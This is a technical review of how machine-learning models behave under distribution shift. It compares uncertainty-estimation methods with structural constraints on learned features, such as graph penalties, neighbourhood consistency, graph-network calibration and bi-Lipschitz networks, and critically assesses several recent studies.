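# Structural constraints and the reliability of learned representations under distribution shift

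## Reliable features and uncertainty estimates as two answers to distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A hospital replaces its scanner, or a satellite photographs a region under haze, and a model that did well on its test set makes more mistakes. Its reported confidence often stays high, so the people who rely on it get no warning. Researchers have responded in two broad ways. They estimate how likely each output is to be wrong and hold back the doubtful ones, or they constrain training so that the model's internal features keep the same meaning when the data change.

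A neural network that classifies images first turns the input $x$ into a vector of numbers, $z = f(x)$. Researchers call this vector the representation and its components the features. The last part of the network, the head, turns the features into a prediction. The head is usually linear, and a function called softmax converts its raw scores (the logits) into positive numbers that add up to one:

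$$\hat p(y \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wz + b)_y$$

The model predicts the class with the largest number, and that number is its confidence. Since the head's only input is $z$, it will make errors wherever the features no longer represent what they did in training.

Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), chooses $f$ and the head together so as to minimise the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

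$$\min_{f, W, b} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(W f(x_i) + b, \; y_i\big)$$

The loss $\ell$ is large when the model gives the true label a low probability. The training examples often come from several environments, each a set of data gathered under one set of conditions, such as one hospital or one camera, and ERM pools them. Suppose a network learns to recognise pneumonia from the X-rays of two hospitals, one of which treats far more severe cases. If the two hospitals' machines produce visibly different images, the look of the image predicts pneumonia in the pooled data, and using it lowers the average loss, but it does not predict pneumonia at a third hospital. A feature that predicts the label in training but not after the shift is called spurious. The ERM objective does not distinguish spurious features from reliable ones, such as a shadow on the lung.

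### What can change

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label, $p(y \mid x)$, does not. For example, thin cloud over farmland changes the pixels in a satellite image, but the correct label is still farmland. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), a study of satellite-image models, counts such a change as covariate shift only to the extent that the label remains recoverable from the image. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) similarly separates corruptions that leave the mapping from input to output valid from shifts in which the input carries less information about the answer. When solid cloud hides the fields, no representation can recover the label from the image, and the sensible response is to abstain.

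In label shift, the frequencies of the classes change, but the appearance of each class does not. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, encountered this in OCTMNIST, a benchmark of retinal scans whose official training and test sets have different class proportions. Under label shift, a classifier's probabilities lean towards the classes that were common in training. With an estimate of the new proportions, one can correct for this without changing the features, by multiplying each class probability by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one and rescaling. In the retinal experiments, the correction closed about 40% of the gap between the models' accuracy and the higher stability of their predictions under small changes to the image, so label shift explained only part of that gap.

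The relation between a feature and the label can also change, which the literature often calls concept shift. In the X-ray example, suppose the hospital with the severe cases starts to image all its patients, including healthy ones, on the same machine. Every new image still looks like images from the training set, but the look that the machine gives its images no longer predicts disease. An uncertainty estimate based on how unfamiliar an input looks would not detect this change.

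Finally, inputs may belong to classes that were absent from training. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) took networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes, and tested them on photographs of house numbers, so any class the networks predicted was wrong.

Two research problems grew out of these cases. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognizing that an input does not come from the training distribution, and OOD generalization means continuing to perform well on data from a different distribution. Only detection makes sense for house numbers shown to an animal classifier, while generalization is much more desirable for hazy farmland. Real shifts tend to be of several kinds at once. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*,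 used eye photographs in which the equipment, patient population and disease prevalence all changed together.

### How the main uncertainty methods work

Uncertainty estimation gives each output a score for how likely it is to be wrong. The score that takes the least computation is one minus the softmax confidence, and it is hard to improve on for familiar data. Kalita and Singh compared it with a score based on whether a prediction stays the same under small rotations, blurs and similar changes. For networks with frozen features, this second score was worse at identifying errors on clean images and took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

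Temperature scaling adjusts the confidence after training. It divides all logits by one number $T$, giving the output $\mathrm{softmax}((Wz+b)/T)$, and picks the $T$ that maximizes the likelihood of the true labels in a held-out set. A $T$ above one spreads the probability more evenly across classes. Scaling never changes the predicted class. In a two-class problem it also keeps the inputs in the same order of confidence, so it corrects the confidence values without improving the choice of which inputs to withhold predictions for.

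A deep ensemble consists of $M$ networks that start from different random weights and train separately, and its output is the average of theirs:

$$\hat p_{\text{ens}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \hat p_m(y \mid x)$$

On inputs like the training data, the members mostly agree. Elsewhere, training did not force them to agree, and their disagreement makes the averaged prediction less confident. Monte Carlo dropout approximates this with a single network. Dropout switches off a random share of the units at every training step. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at test time, running the same input through the network several times and using the spread of the results to estimate uncertainty. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) explains that separate training runs end in distinct solutions, whereas dropout samples stay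 close to one and therefore understate the uncertainty. The ensemble, however, requires $M$ times the training and memory of a single network.

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that includes the true label with probability at least $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated error rate. A common version computes the score $1 - \hat p(y_i \mid x_i)$ for each of $n$ calibration examples with known labels. The score is high when the model gave the true label little probability. The threshold is the $m$-th smallest score, with $m = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, so with 999 examples and $\alpha = 0.1$ it is the 900th. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score does not exceed the threshold. A large set indicates that the model is uncertain. The guarantee holds for any network, provided the calibration and test examples are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them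 would leave their joint distribution the same. Distribution shift violates this condition. Even without a shift, the guarantee is an average over all inputs, and coverage may fall below $1-\alpha$ for a particular class or group of patients.

A last family looks at where the features of a new input lie. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, fit a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class, with mean $\mu_c$ and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$. One can then compute the Mahalanobis distance from a class, which counts a step as long if it goes in a direction where the class varies little, or the overall density of the training features at that point:

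$$d_c(x)^2 = (z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c), \qquad -\log p(z) = -\log \sum_c p(c)\, \mathcal N(z; \mu_c, \Sigma)$$

Large values indicate an unfamiliar input, but the scores are only as reliable as $f$. If $f$ maps an unfamiliar input to the same point as a familiar one, the distance between them is zero and the unfamiliar input goes undetected.

A further objection is that an input's distance from the training data is an imperfect measure of the chance of error. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) illustrates this with a classifier that takes a single number as input. If the training data cluster around the decision boundary and the test data cover the whole range, many test inputs lie far from any training data, yet the classifier does well on them because it learned the boundary precisely. If the training data lie only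 at the two extremes, the boundary is poorly determined and accuracy suffers in the middle.

### Calibration and selective prediction

Researchers judge uncertainty scores by two different standards. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed frequency of being right: of all predictions made with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the $N$ predictions into $B$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence over the bins $S_b$:

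$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{|S_b|}{N} \, \big| \mathrm{acc}(S_b) - \mathrm{conf}(S_b) \big|$$

If a model makes all its predictions with confidence 0.9 and gets 70% of them right, its ECE is 0.2. A known weakness of ECE is that it depends on how one draws the bins. Another is that a predictor can score perfectly by ignoring the input and always outputting the overall class frequencies, as Ovadia and colleagues point out.

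Selective prediction means answering only where uncertainty is low. Let $u(x)$ be the uncertainty score and let the system answer when $u(x) \le \tau$. Coverage $\phi$ is the share of inputs it answers, and risk $R$ is the error rate on them:

$$\phi(\tau) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf 1\{u(x_i) \le \tau\}, \qquad R(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf 1\{u(x_i) \le \tau\}\, \mathbf 1\{\hat y_i \ne y_i\}}{\sum_i \mathbf 1\{u(x_i) \le \tau\}}$$

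The risk at coverage $c$ is $R(\tau)$ at the threshold $\tau$ where $\phi(\tau) = c$. Unlike ECE, it depends only on how the score ranks the inputs. A badly calibrated model can still rank its errors last, and some well-calibrated models do not.

### How the estimates themselves degrade

Both standards are easiest to meet on data like the training data, where they matter least. Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under shift. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, and tested them on 80 distorted versions of the test images (16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths). Accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates both fell for every method. Over the distorted versions of CIFAR-10, the upper quartile of ECE, the value that the worst quarter of versions exceeded, was 0.288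 for the plain network, 0.180 with temperature scaling, 0.174 with Monte Carlo dropout and 0.110 for ensembles of ten. On ImageNet, it was 0.164 for the plain network and 0.053 for the ensembles. Ensembles of five gave most of the benefit.

That made ensembles the standard recommendation, though some results from the same experiments were weaker. On a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, with randomly scrambled input categories as the shift, the ensemble's median ECE was 0.100, compared with 0.097 for the plain network. Temperature scaling was slightly worse, at 0.113. In a test on bacterial DNA sequences that mixed known classes with sixty unknown ones, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was at least 0.9.

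Artificial distortions are convenient but perhaps unrepresentative of natural shifts. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as new mammography scanners and new staining protocols for tissue slides. Ensembles still helped, and so did starting from a large pretrained network, whichever calibration method was used. For single models, adding a few unrelated photographs of textures to the data used to set the temperature improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks. This probably works because fitting the temperature to meaningless images as well makes it higher, which lowers confidence on all inputs. That would also explain why better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on ordinary data. For ensembles, adding the texture photographs often did harm.

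In a recent study, Lehmann and colleagues froze 16 pretrained image networks and trained a linear probe (a linear classifier) on each one's features. They then added synthetic cloud, sensor noise and motion blur to the test images of four classification datasets. Mean accuracy fell from 0.84 on clean images to 0.34 at the third of five cloud levels and 0.15 at the fifth. For the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images, mean expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.034 on clean images to 0.400 at the third cloud level, and was 0.403 there after temperature scaling. The temperature was fitted on 400 clean images, so it did not account for cloud. A more elaborate head, a Gaussian process, roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean data.

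Selective prediction failed as well. On clean images, withholding the least confident 10% raised accuracy on the rest, but this gain shrank to nothing as the corruption grew. At the heaviest cloud level, some of the lost accuracy is surely unavoidable, since the clouds cover the whole scene. The overconfidence is the real failure, because a system ought to abstain on those images. The corruptions are synthetic and the networks stayed frozen, so the numbers may not carry over to fully fine-tuned models.

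Good calibration under shift may still be achievable. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a training method that reaches lower ECE than most competing methods on distorted CIFAR images at every strength of distortion, and reports good calibration for a language model on question sets outside its fine-tuning data. However, the method's own developers produced these results, and on the most familiar kind of benchmark. Tests across scanners and hospitals would be more persuasive. Uncertainty scores can also be too cautious. Zhou and colleagues show an example in which a score was trained on natural photographs to predict a model's errors. On cartoon pictures of a lynx, it indicated high uncertainty whether or not the model had recognised the animal. A system that withheld answers when this score was high would make few mistakes on cartoons, but only because it would rarely answer.

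### Constraining the features instead

A structural constraint is a penalty, an architecture or a training condition that limits which representations a network can learn, on the strength of a claim about the data. In the penalty form, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(W f(x_i) + b, \; y_i\big) + \lambda\, \Omega(f)$$

where $\Omega(f)$ measures how far the representation departs from the claim and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters. For the pneumonia network the claim might be that the signs of disease on the lung are the same in every hospital. A penalty built on it would push out the feature that registers the look of the machine, even though this raises the average training loss.

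Whether a constraint helps depends on whether its assumption about the task is correct, and a wrong constraint makes the predictions worse. Removing colour from the features is harmless for reading handwritten digits but damaging for grading skin lesions, where colour is evidence. Uncertainty methods also rely on assumptions, such as exchangeability or a validation set that resembles future data, but when those fail the predictions are no worse than before.

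Suppose a classifier gets 600 of 1,000 shifted inputs right. A perfect uncertainty score would let it answer exactly those 600 and defer the other 400 to a person. Suppose a better feature would instead raise the number of correct answers to 750. The classifier would then make fewer errors, but the feature would not identify which 250 answers were wrong.

| | Answered | Right | Wrong | Deferred | Coverage | Risk |
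|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 0 | 100% | 40% |
| Original, perfect score | 600 | 600 | 0 | 400 | 60% | 0% |
| Original, uninformative score | 600 | 360 | 240 | 400 | 60% | 40% |
| Better feature | 1,000 | 750 | 250 | 0 | 100% | 25% |
| Better feature, perfect score | 750 | 750 | 0 | 250 | 75% | 0% |

The perfect score separates the classifier's correct answers from its wrong ones but does not correct any of them. The better feature produces 150 more correct answers, but the user cannot tell which quarter of the output is wrong. If each error incurs a loss of $e$ and each deferral a loss of $d$, the total loss is $400d$ with the score and $250e$ with the feature, so the score is preferable when an error is more than 1.6 times as bad as a deferral. This is nearly always true when reading tissue slides. A vehicle in moving traffic may have nobody to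 defer to, in which case the feature is more useful.

Perfect scores do not exist. The third row of the table shows the opposite extreme, a score unrelated to the errors, which defers 400 inputs without changing the risk. Calibration alone does not protect against this. A classifier with accuracy 0.60 that reports confidence 0.60 on all 1,000 inputs has an ECE of zero, but its confidence does not distinguish errors from correct predictions. If it reported 0.95 throughout, its ECE would be 0.35. With the better feature and the same confidence, the ECE would fall to 0.20 because accuracy would be closer to 0.95. Some of the advantage that Roschewitz and colleagues found for pretrained networks may likewise come from higher accuracy, because those networks were also more accurate under shift.

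The last row of the table combines the two approaches by training a constrained representation, putting an ensemble of heads on it and deferring the uncertain cases. They are compatible in principle, but in practice they can interfere with each other. Lehmann and colleagues corrupted images and measured how much the arrangement of the features changed, on a similarity scale where 1 means no change. Networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images scored about 0.82 and those pretrained on everyday photographs about 0.61. The steadier features had lost just as much information about the label, and their heads made confident errors on badly displaced inputs more than twice as often (14% of test images against 6%). One explanation is that a head can lower its confidence only if the features move. The evidence is a correlation across 15 networks that also differ in architecture and training recipe,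 and one of them, Panopticon, has steady features and the least overconfidence of all. Still, it is a reason for care with constraints that make features insensitive to some change in the input. Such constraints are safe if the information about the label survives that change, but otherwise they may keep the uncertainty estimate from reflecting the loss.

Some constraints exist mainly to improve uncertainty estimates. Distance-aware networks, for example, roughly preserve the distances between inputs, so an unfamiliar input stays far from the training data in feature space and the head can lower its confidence. Other methods model uncertainty in the representation itself. This is needed because, as Gillis and Trappenberg note, methods that confine uncertainty to the last layer ignore any uncertainty about the features.

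## Tying related inputs together with a graph

Some relationships between inputs are known before training starts, such as two scans coming from the same patient or one research paper citing another. A graph records these relationships, with a node for each input and links between related ones. A penalty can then keep the features of linked inputs close. *Beyond Predictive Uncertainty* (Yang, 2026), a preprint, combines this constraint with an estimate of the uncertainty in the features themselves. Yang argues that representations should be reliable, not only predictions. By this he means that features should change little under noise and come with a measure of their own uncertainty, whatever head later uses them.

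### The training objective

For each input $x_i$, the encoder outputs a mean vector $\mu_i$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$. The mean takes the place of the usual feature vector, and the covariance describes how far, and in which directions, the features might deviate from it. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{task}}(\mu_1, \dots, \mu_n) \;+\; \lambda_u \, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi(\Sigma_i) \;+\; \lambda_s \sum_{(i,j) \in S} w_{ij}\Big( \|\mu_i - \mu_j\|^2 + \psi(\Sigma_i, \Sigma_j) \Big)$$

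The task loss depends on the application and can be an ordinary classification loss. The function $\phi$ reduces a covariance matrix to one number, either its trace (the sum of the variances) or the logarithm of its determinant, so the middle term penalises diffuse representations. The last sum runs over the set of links $S$. Each link has a weight $w_{ij}$ based on how much one trusts it, and $\psi$ penalises linked inputs whose covariances do not match. The constants $\lambda_u$ and $\lambda_s$ set the strength of the two penalties.

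The squared distances are the core of the graph constraint. Suppose three inputs have the one-dimensional features 0, 1 and 3, and links of weight 1 join them in a chain. The penalty is $(0-1)^2 + (1-3)^2 = 1 + 4 = 5$. The distance between the two ends does not count, because no link joins them. The same number comes out of a matrix formula:

$$\sum_{(i,j) \in S} w_{ij} \|\mu_i - \mu_j\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}(Z^\top L Z), \qquad L_{\text{chain}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

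Here $Z$ has one row of features per input, and $L$ is the graph Laplacian. The diagonal of $L$ holds the total weight of each node's links, and its other entries are the negatives of the link weights. The penalty is a convex function of the features, with gradient $2LZ$. For the chain, the gradient is $(-2, -2, 4)$, so a gradient step of size 0.1 moves the features to 0.2, 1.2 and 2.6 and lowers the penalty to 2.96. With further steps, all three features converge to their mean of 4/3, where the penalty is zero.

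Without a task loss, every graph leads to this result. Each term is a weight times a square, so the total reaches zero only when the two ends of every link have equal features. All inputs connected by a path then have the same features. Yang proves that the minimisers are exactly the representations that are constant on each connected part of the graph. A head could not tell such inputs apart, so the task loss has to keep their features distinct. If the task loss is the sum of the three points' squared distances from their original values, with the same weight as the penalty, the optimum is 0.625, 1.25 and 2.125, which leaves the points closer together but still distinct.

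The penalty comes from manifold regularization, which Belkin, Niyogi and Sindhwani described in 2006. Their method links nearby inputs, assuming that the data lie on a low-dimensional curved surface (a manifold) and that the label changes slowly along it. Since the penalty needs no labels, unlabelled inputs can help shape the features. However, the penalty depends on the scale of the features. Dividing all features by ten and multiplying the head's weights by ten leaves every prediction the same but cuts the penalty to a hundredth. Training therefore has to limit the head's weights or fix the scale of the features, or the network can reduce the penalty just by shrinking the features.

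A more serious problem is that Yang leaves the probabilistic machinery open, so the objective as written does not explain why the covariances should be related to the model's errors. The task loss depends only on the means, so it gives the model no reason to output a large covariance for inputs on which it is likely to be wrong. The other terms favour covariances that are small and similar. With the trace as $\phi$, these terms are smallest when every covariance is zero. With the log-determinant, there is no minimum, because the logarithm of a shrinking volume falls without limit. Variational autoencoders, which also output a mean and a covariance, avoid this by penalising departures from a fixed distribution with non-zero variance.

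### The synthetic experiment

Yang tested the framework on artificial data. Each example starts as a hidden vector from one of several clusters, and a small random network with fixed weights turns it into the observed input. The task is to identify the cluster. The graph in this experiment links groups of hidden dimensions that vary together, not inputs, so the experiment tests a different constraint from the penalty above.

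The implementation is much simpler than the objective. The encoder is a ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. A fixed matrix $M$, built from the graph, then mixes the features of linked groups. All inputs share a single covariance estimate. Each of the four variants uses a linear classifier on the features: a baseline, one with the covariance, one with the graph, and a full model with both.

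One shift added random noise with a standard deviation of up to 2.0 to the test inputs, and the other added or removed links in the graph at random with probability $p$. All four variants had similar accuracy throughout, falling from about 1.0 on clean data to between 0.78 and 0.81 under the strongest noise, and calibration worsened as the shifts grew. The similar accuracy is unsurprising because, if $M$ is invertible, a linear classifier can undo it by multiplying its weights by $M^{-1}$, so adding the graph doesn't let the classifier compute anything new.

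The claimed benefit is in selective prediction, which the preprint reports only for the two variants with a covariance. At a noise level of 1.0 and with an intact graph, the covariance-only variant had a risk below about 0.04 when it answered every input and about 0.01 when it abstained on the most uncertain 90%. For 1,000 inputs, that means about one error in 100 answers, compared with up to about 40 errors if it answered them all.

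It is unclear what produced this ranking. Yang describes the uncertainty score as a scalar derived from $\Sigma_i$, but a global covariance is the same for every input, so a score computed from it alone cannot rank inputs. The ranking must have depended on some other quantity that varies between inputs, perhaps the distance of the features from the training mean. The comparison is also unfair to the variants without a covariance. They supposedly cannot lower risk by reducing coverage, but every variant outputs softmax confidences, which the preprint uses to compute its calibration errors. The natural baseline would have been to withhold the least confident predictions, which Kalita and Singh found works well on familiar data.

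A "robustness" measure has a similar problem. It is the mean distance between the features computed with the true graph and those computed with a corrupted one. With 20% corruption, it was about 0.85 for the graph model and near zero for the baseline. Yang takes the larger number as evidence that the graph has shaped the representation. That is true, but it follows from the design, because only the graph model uses the graph. Lower values would indicate more robustness, so the baseline scores better simply because it ignores the graph.

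The theory does not fill these gaps. One proposition shows that risk rises with coverage, provided the uncertainty score never ranks a riskier input as safer. Another shows that Gaussian confidence regions have the right coverage, provided the features follow the stated Gaussian. An experiment would have to show whether these conditions hold for a trained network, and the preprint has none on real data. The case for the combined method therefore rests on a barely tested intuition.

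### Why movement of features is a poor measure

Measuring how far features move has a more general flaw. In *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models*, Park, Julistiono and colleagues (2026) study networks that learn general-purpose features without labels. They prove that two such networks can assign very different features to the same input and still lead to identical predictions on every task. Suppose one network gives an input the feature 3, and a second, its mirror image, gives $-3$. A head with weight 2 on the first and a head with weight $-2$ on the second both output 6. The general proof replaces the change of sign with any invertible linear map $A$. If $f_1 = A f_2$ and $g_1$ is the best head for $f_1$, then $g_1 \circ A$ is the best head for $f_2$, and both give the same prediction. The features can differ by as much as the size of the feature space allows.

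The theorem assumes that each network has its own head. If the head stays fixed while the features move, predictions can change, but only when the movement has a component in a direction the head uses. A linear head for ten classes on 512 features ignores at least 502 independent directions. Even a small movement in one of the directions it uses can change the prediction for an input near the decision boundary. Stable features are also not necessarily useful, since a network that maps every input to the same point has perfectly stable features that cannot be used to distinguish classes.

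Park and colleagues instead define the reliability of a representation by its use. The features of an input are reliable if heads trained on them for many different tasks predict well for that input. Computing this directly requires labels for all the tasks, so the researchers propose an estimate that needs none, called neighbourhood consistency. One trains $M$ networks from different random starts and takes a set of reference inputs. For each network $i$, one finds the set $N_i(x)$ of the $k$ reference inputs whose features lie closest to those of $x$. The score measures how much these sets overlap across pairs of networks:

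$$\mathrm{NC}_k(x) = \frac{1}{M^2} \sum_{i<j} \frac{|N_i(x) \cap N_j(x)|}{|N_i(x) \cup N_j(x)|}$$

If an input's three nearest neighbours are $a$, $b$, $c$ in one network and $b$, $c$, $d$ in another, the networks share two of the four distinct neighbours, so the overlap is 0.5. Mirroring or rotating a feature space leaves the neighbours unchanged, so these irrelevant differences do not affect the score. The score falls when a picture of a fox lies among dogs in one network and among cats in another.

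A second theorem explains why shared neighbours are informative. Suppose some reference input stays within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ in every network, and no head changes its output by more than $K$ times the distance between two feature vectors. If the predictions for the reference input have a standard deviation of $s$ across networks, then

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\text{predictions for } x\big) \le \big(\sqrt{2}\, K \varepsilon + s\big)^2$$

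With $K = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $s = 0.05$, the standard deviation of the networks' outputs for $x$ is at most about 0.19. The outputs can be close to each other and still be wrong, so accuracy has to be measured by experiment.

Park and colleagues trained ensembles of ten image networks with three label-free training methods and two network sizes. They ranked test images by neighbourhood consistency, using 5,000 reference images and $k = 100$, and compared this ranking with one based on performance across many two-class tasks. Kendall's $\tau$ measures the agreement between two rankings, from $-1$ (reversed) to 1 (identical). When training and test images came from the same dataset, $\tau$ lay between 0.17 and 0.37 for performance measured by the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Ranking by the variance of the features, the direct measure of movement, gave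 a $\tau$ between $-0.19$ and 0.11. It was negative in eight of twelve settings, meaning that images whose features varied more tended to have better predictions in those settings.

These correlations are modest. A $\tau$ of 0.37 means that, for two randomly chosen images, the score identifies the more reliable one 68% of the time. When the networks were trained on one image collection and the tasks came from three others, $\tau$ fell to between 0.01 and 0.16, and the length of the feature vector did better in seven of eighteen settings. The score was still the only measure whose correlation stayed positive in every setting.

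Training ten networks takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also tried a version that adds random noise to the weights of a single network. On familiar datasets, this version's $\tau$ was between 0.12 and 0.32. Both versions estimate the uncertainty of features, which can help a user decide which inputs to withhold or which pretrained network to choose. Unlike a graph penalty, they do not change what the network learns.

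### When the links change

Graph neural networks provide evidence from real data on what tying inputs together does under shift. Each layer averages a node's features with those of its neighbours and then applies a learned transformation. The averaging is closely related to the graph penalty, because with unit weights, a gradient step of size $1/(2d)$ on the penalty moves a node with $d$ links exactly to the mean of its neighbours. However, the penalty uses the links only during training, so the trained encoder needs only the input. A graph neural network also uses the links at test time, so a change in the links is itself a distribution shift.

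Averaging neighbours' features helps if linked nodes mostly share a class. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, analysed this in a simple model with two classes and a linear classifier. Let $h$ be the share of links that join nodes of the same class, and let the features of the two classes centre on $+r$ and $-r$. For a node in the $+r$ class, each neighbour contributes $+r$ with probability $h$ and $-r$ otherwise, so averaging multiplies the class signal by $2h - 1$, which is zero at $h = 0.5$. Averaging also reduces the noise, because random deviations cancel out. If $r^2$ equals the variance of the noise and each node has 20 neighbours, a classifier that uses only a node's own features is right 84% of the time. By Bahi's formulas, one that uses the neighbours' average is right about 98% of the time at $h = 0.8$ but only 74% at $h = 0.6$.

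Confidence does not follow accuracy down. If the classifier has calibrated probabilities on a training graph with share $h_s$ and then meets a graph with share $h_t$, a prediction with logit $t > 0$ has confidence $1/(1 + e^{-t})$ but is right with probability $1/(1 + e^{-\kappa t})$, where

$$\kappa = \frac{(2h_t - 1)\,\big(1 + 4h_s(1-h_s)\rho\big)}{(2h_s - 1)\,\big(1 + 4h_t(1-h_t)\rho\big)}$$

If the share falls from 0.8 to 0.6, $\kappa \approx 0.28$, and predictions made with 90% confidence are right only 65% of the time. If the share rises to 0.9 instead, the same predictions are right 97% of the time and the model is underconfident. In both cases, dividing the logits by the temperature $T = 1/\kappa$ restores calibration but not the lost accuracy.

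The formula matched simulations closely but was difficult to use on real graphs. When Bahi added noise to the node features of five such graphs, a single temperature fitted on labels from the shifted data brought the expected calibration error to 0.024 or less on all five. Such labels are usually unavailable in deployment, and without them the correction requires an estimate of the model's accuracy. Bahi's label-free method left calibration worse than no correction on every graph. On a graph of Amazon products, it estimated the accuracy at 0.81 when the true value was 0.38, and the calibration error rose from 0.085 to 0.432.

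In *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts*, Bazhenov, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2023) tested models on nodes whose position in the graph differed from that of the training nodes. They used eight graphs of citations, co-authorships and products bought together, and sorted the nodes of each by one of three properties: popularity (a node's PageRank, the share of time a random walk along the links spends there), locality (closeness to one central node) or density (the share of pairs of a node's neighbours that are linked). Training nodes came from one half of the ordering, and shifted test nodes were the 40% at the far end. They measured how much the accuracy of an ordinary graph network fell and whether the entropy of its softmax output (how evenly it spreads probability over the classes) was higher on shifted nodes. They scored the entropy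 by AUROC, the probability, in percent, that a random shifted node gets a higher uncertainty than a random unshifted one, so guessing would score 50.

| Shift | Training nodes | Mean fall in accuracy | Largest fall | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Most popular | 4.4% | 10.0% | 81.4 |
| Locality | Closest to one central node | 13.6% | 30.9% | 85.7 |
| Density | Most densely linked neighbours | 5.5% | 17.1% | 52.1 |

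The locality shift reduced accuracy the most, but the uncertainty score detected it well. The score mostly missed density shifts. This density measures triangles, and Bazhenov and colleagues attribute the failure to standard graph networks' known inability to count them. The average overstates the failure. On the largest graph the AUROC was only 36, but accuracy fell by just 0.1%, so there was little harm to detect. On the citation graph where accuracy fell by 17.1%, the AUROC was 81.6. The score did fail on one of the product graphs, where accuracy fell by 7.9% and the AUROC was 44.

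These shifts are artificial, though at least the popularity shift resembles a natural one. In a citation graph split by date, the older papers, used for training, also have higher PageRank than the newer ones.

In the same study, the researchers loosened each node's tie to its neighbours. They removed one of three graph layers, added a step before the remaining ones that processes each node separately, and added connections that carry a node's own features past the averaging. They also switched to a layer type that treats a node separately from its neighbours. Over seven graphs and three shifts, the modified network was more accurate on shifted nodes in 13 of 21 comparisons and less accurate in two, although its uncertainty was worse at detecting popularity and locality shifts. The researchers made several changes at once, so the weaker averaging may not account for all of the gain. Still,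 the result suggests that the original networks relied on neighbouring nodes more than the shifted graphs justified.

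## Preserving distances between inputs

A graph penalty pulls the features of related inputs together. Ordinary training can do the same to unrelated inputs. In feature collapse, a network maps an unfamiliar input onto the features of a familiar one, so no score computed from the features can be used to distinguish the two inputs.

Collapse occurs because a classifier only has to separate its training classes. Suppose each input consists of two numbers, with cats near $(-1, 0)$ and dogs near $(1, 0)$. The feature $z = x_1$ separates them perfectly, but an input at $(1, 50)$, far from all the training data, has the same feature value as a typical dog. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) shows a trained network that squeezed a plane onto a single line and moved a distant point on top of one of the classes.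 Test accuracy does not reveal the problem. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) describes two small networks that were equally accurate on a pair of crescent-shaped classes, although one gave both classes strongly correlated features.

### Bounds on stretching and shrinking

One remedy is to make distances between features reflect distances between inputs. A map $f$ is bi-Lipschitz if there are positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$ such that, for any two inputs,

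$$L_1 \|x - x'\| \;\le\; \|f(x) - f(x')\| \;\le\; L_2 \|x - x'\|$$

The upper bound alone is the ordinary Lipschitz condition, which prevents small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. The lower bound rules out collapse, in which distant inputs get the same features. The feature $z = x_1$ violates the lower bound because $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 50)$ are 50 apart but both have $z = 1$.

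Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, aim for both bounds with a method called SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process). It requires a residual network, in which each block adds a correction to its input, $h(x) = x + g(x)$. Suppose the correction changes by at most $\alpha$ times the change in its input, with $\alpha < 1$. Two points at distance $d$ before the block are then at least $d - \alpha d$ and at most $d + \alpha d$ apart after it. Over $B$ blocks these factors multiply:

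$$L_1 = (1-\alpha)^B, \qquad L_2 = (1+\alpha)^B$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and ten blocks, $L_1 \approx 0.001$ and $L_2 \approx 58$. An unfamiliar image at a distance of 20 from a training image may then lie 0.02 from it in feature space, while two training images at a distance of 1 may lie 58 apart. The guarantee rules out exact collapse but allows near-collapse. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the constants are 0.35 and 2.6, but each block can do little more than copy its input. The bounds must be somewhat loose, because a network that preserved distances exactly could not map different pictures of dogs close together.

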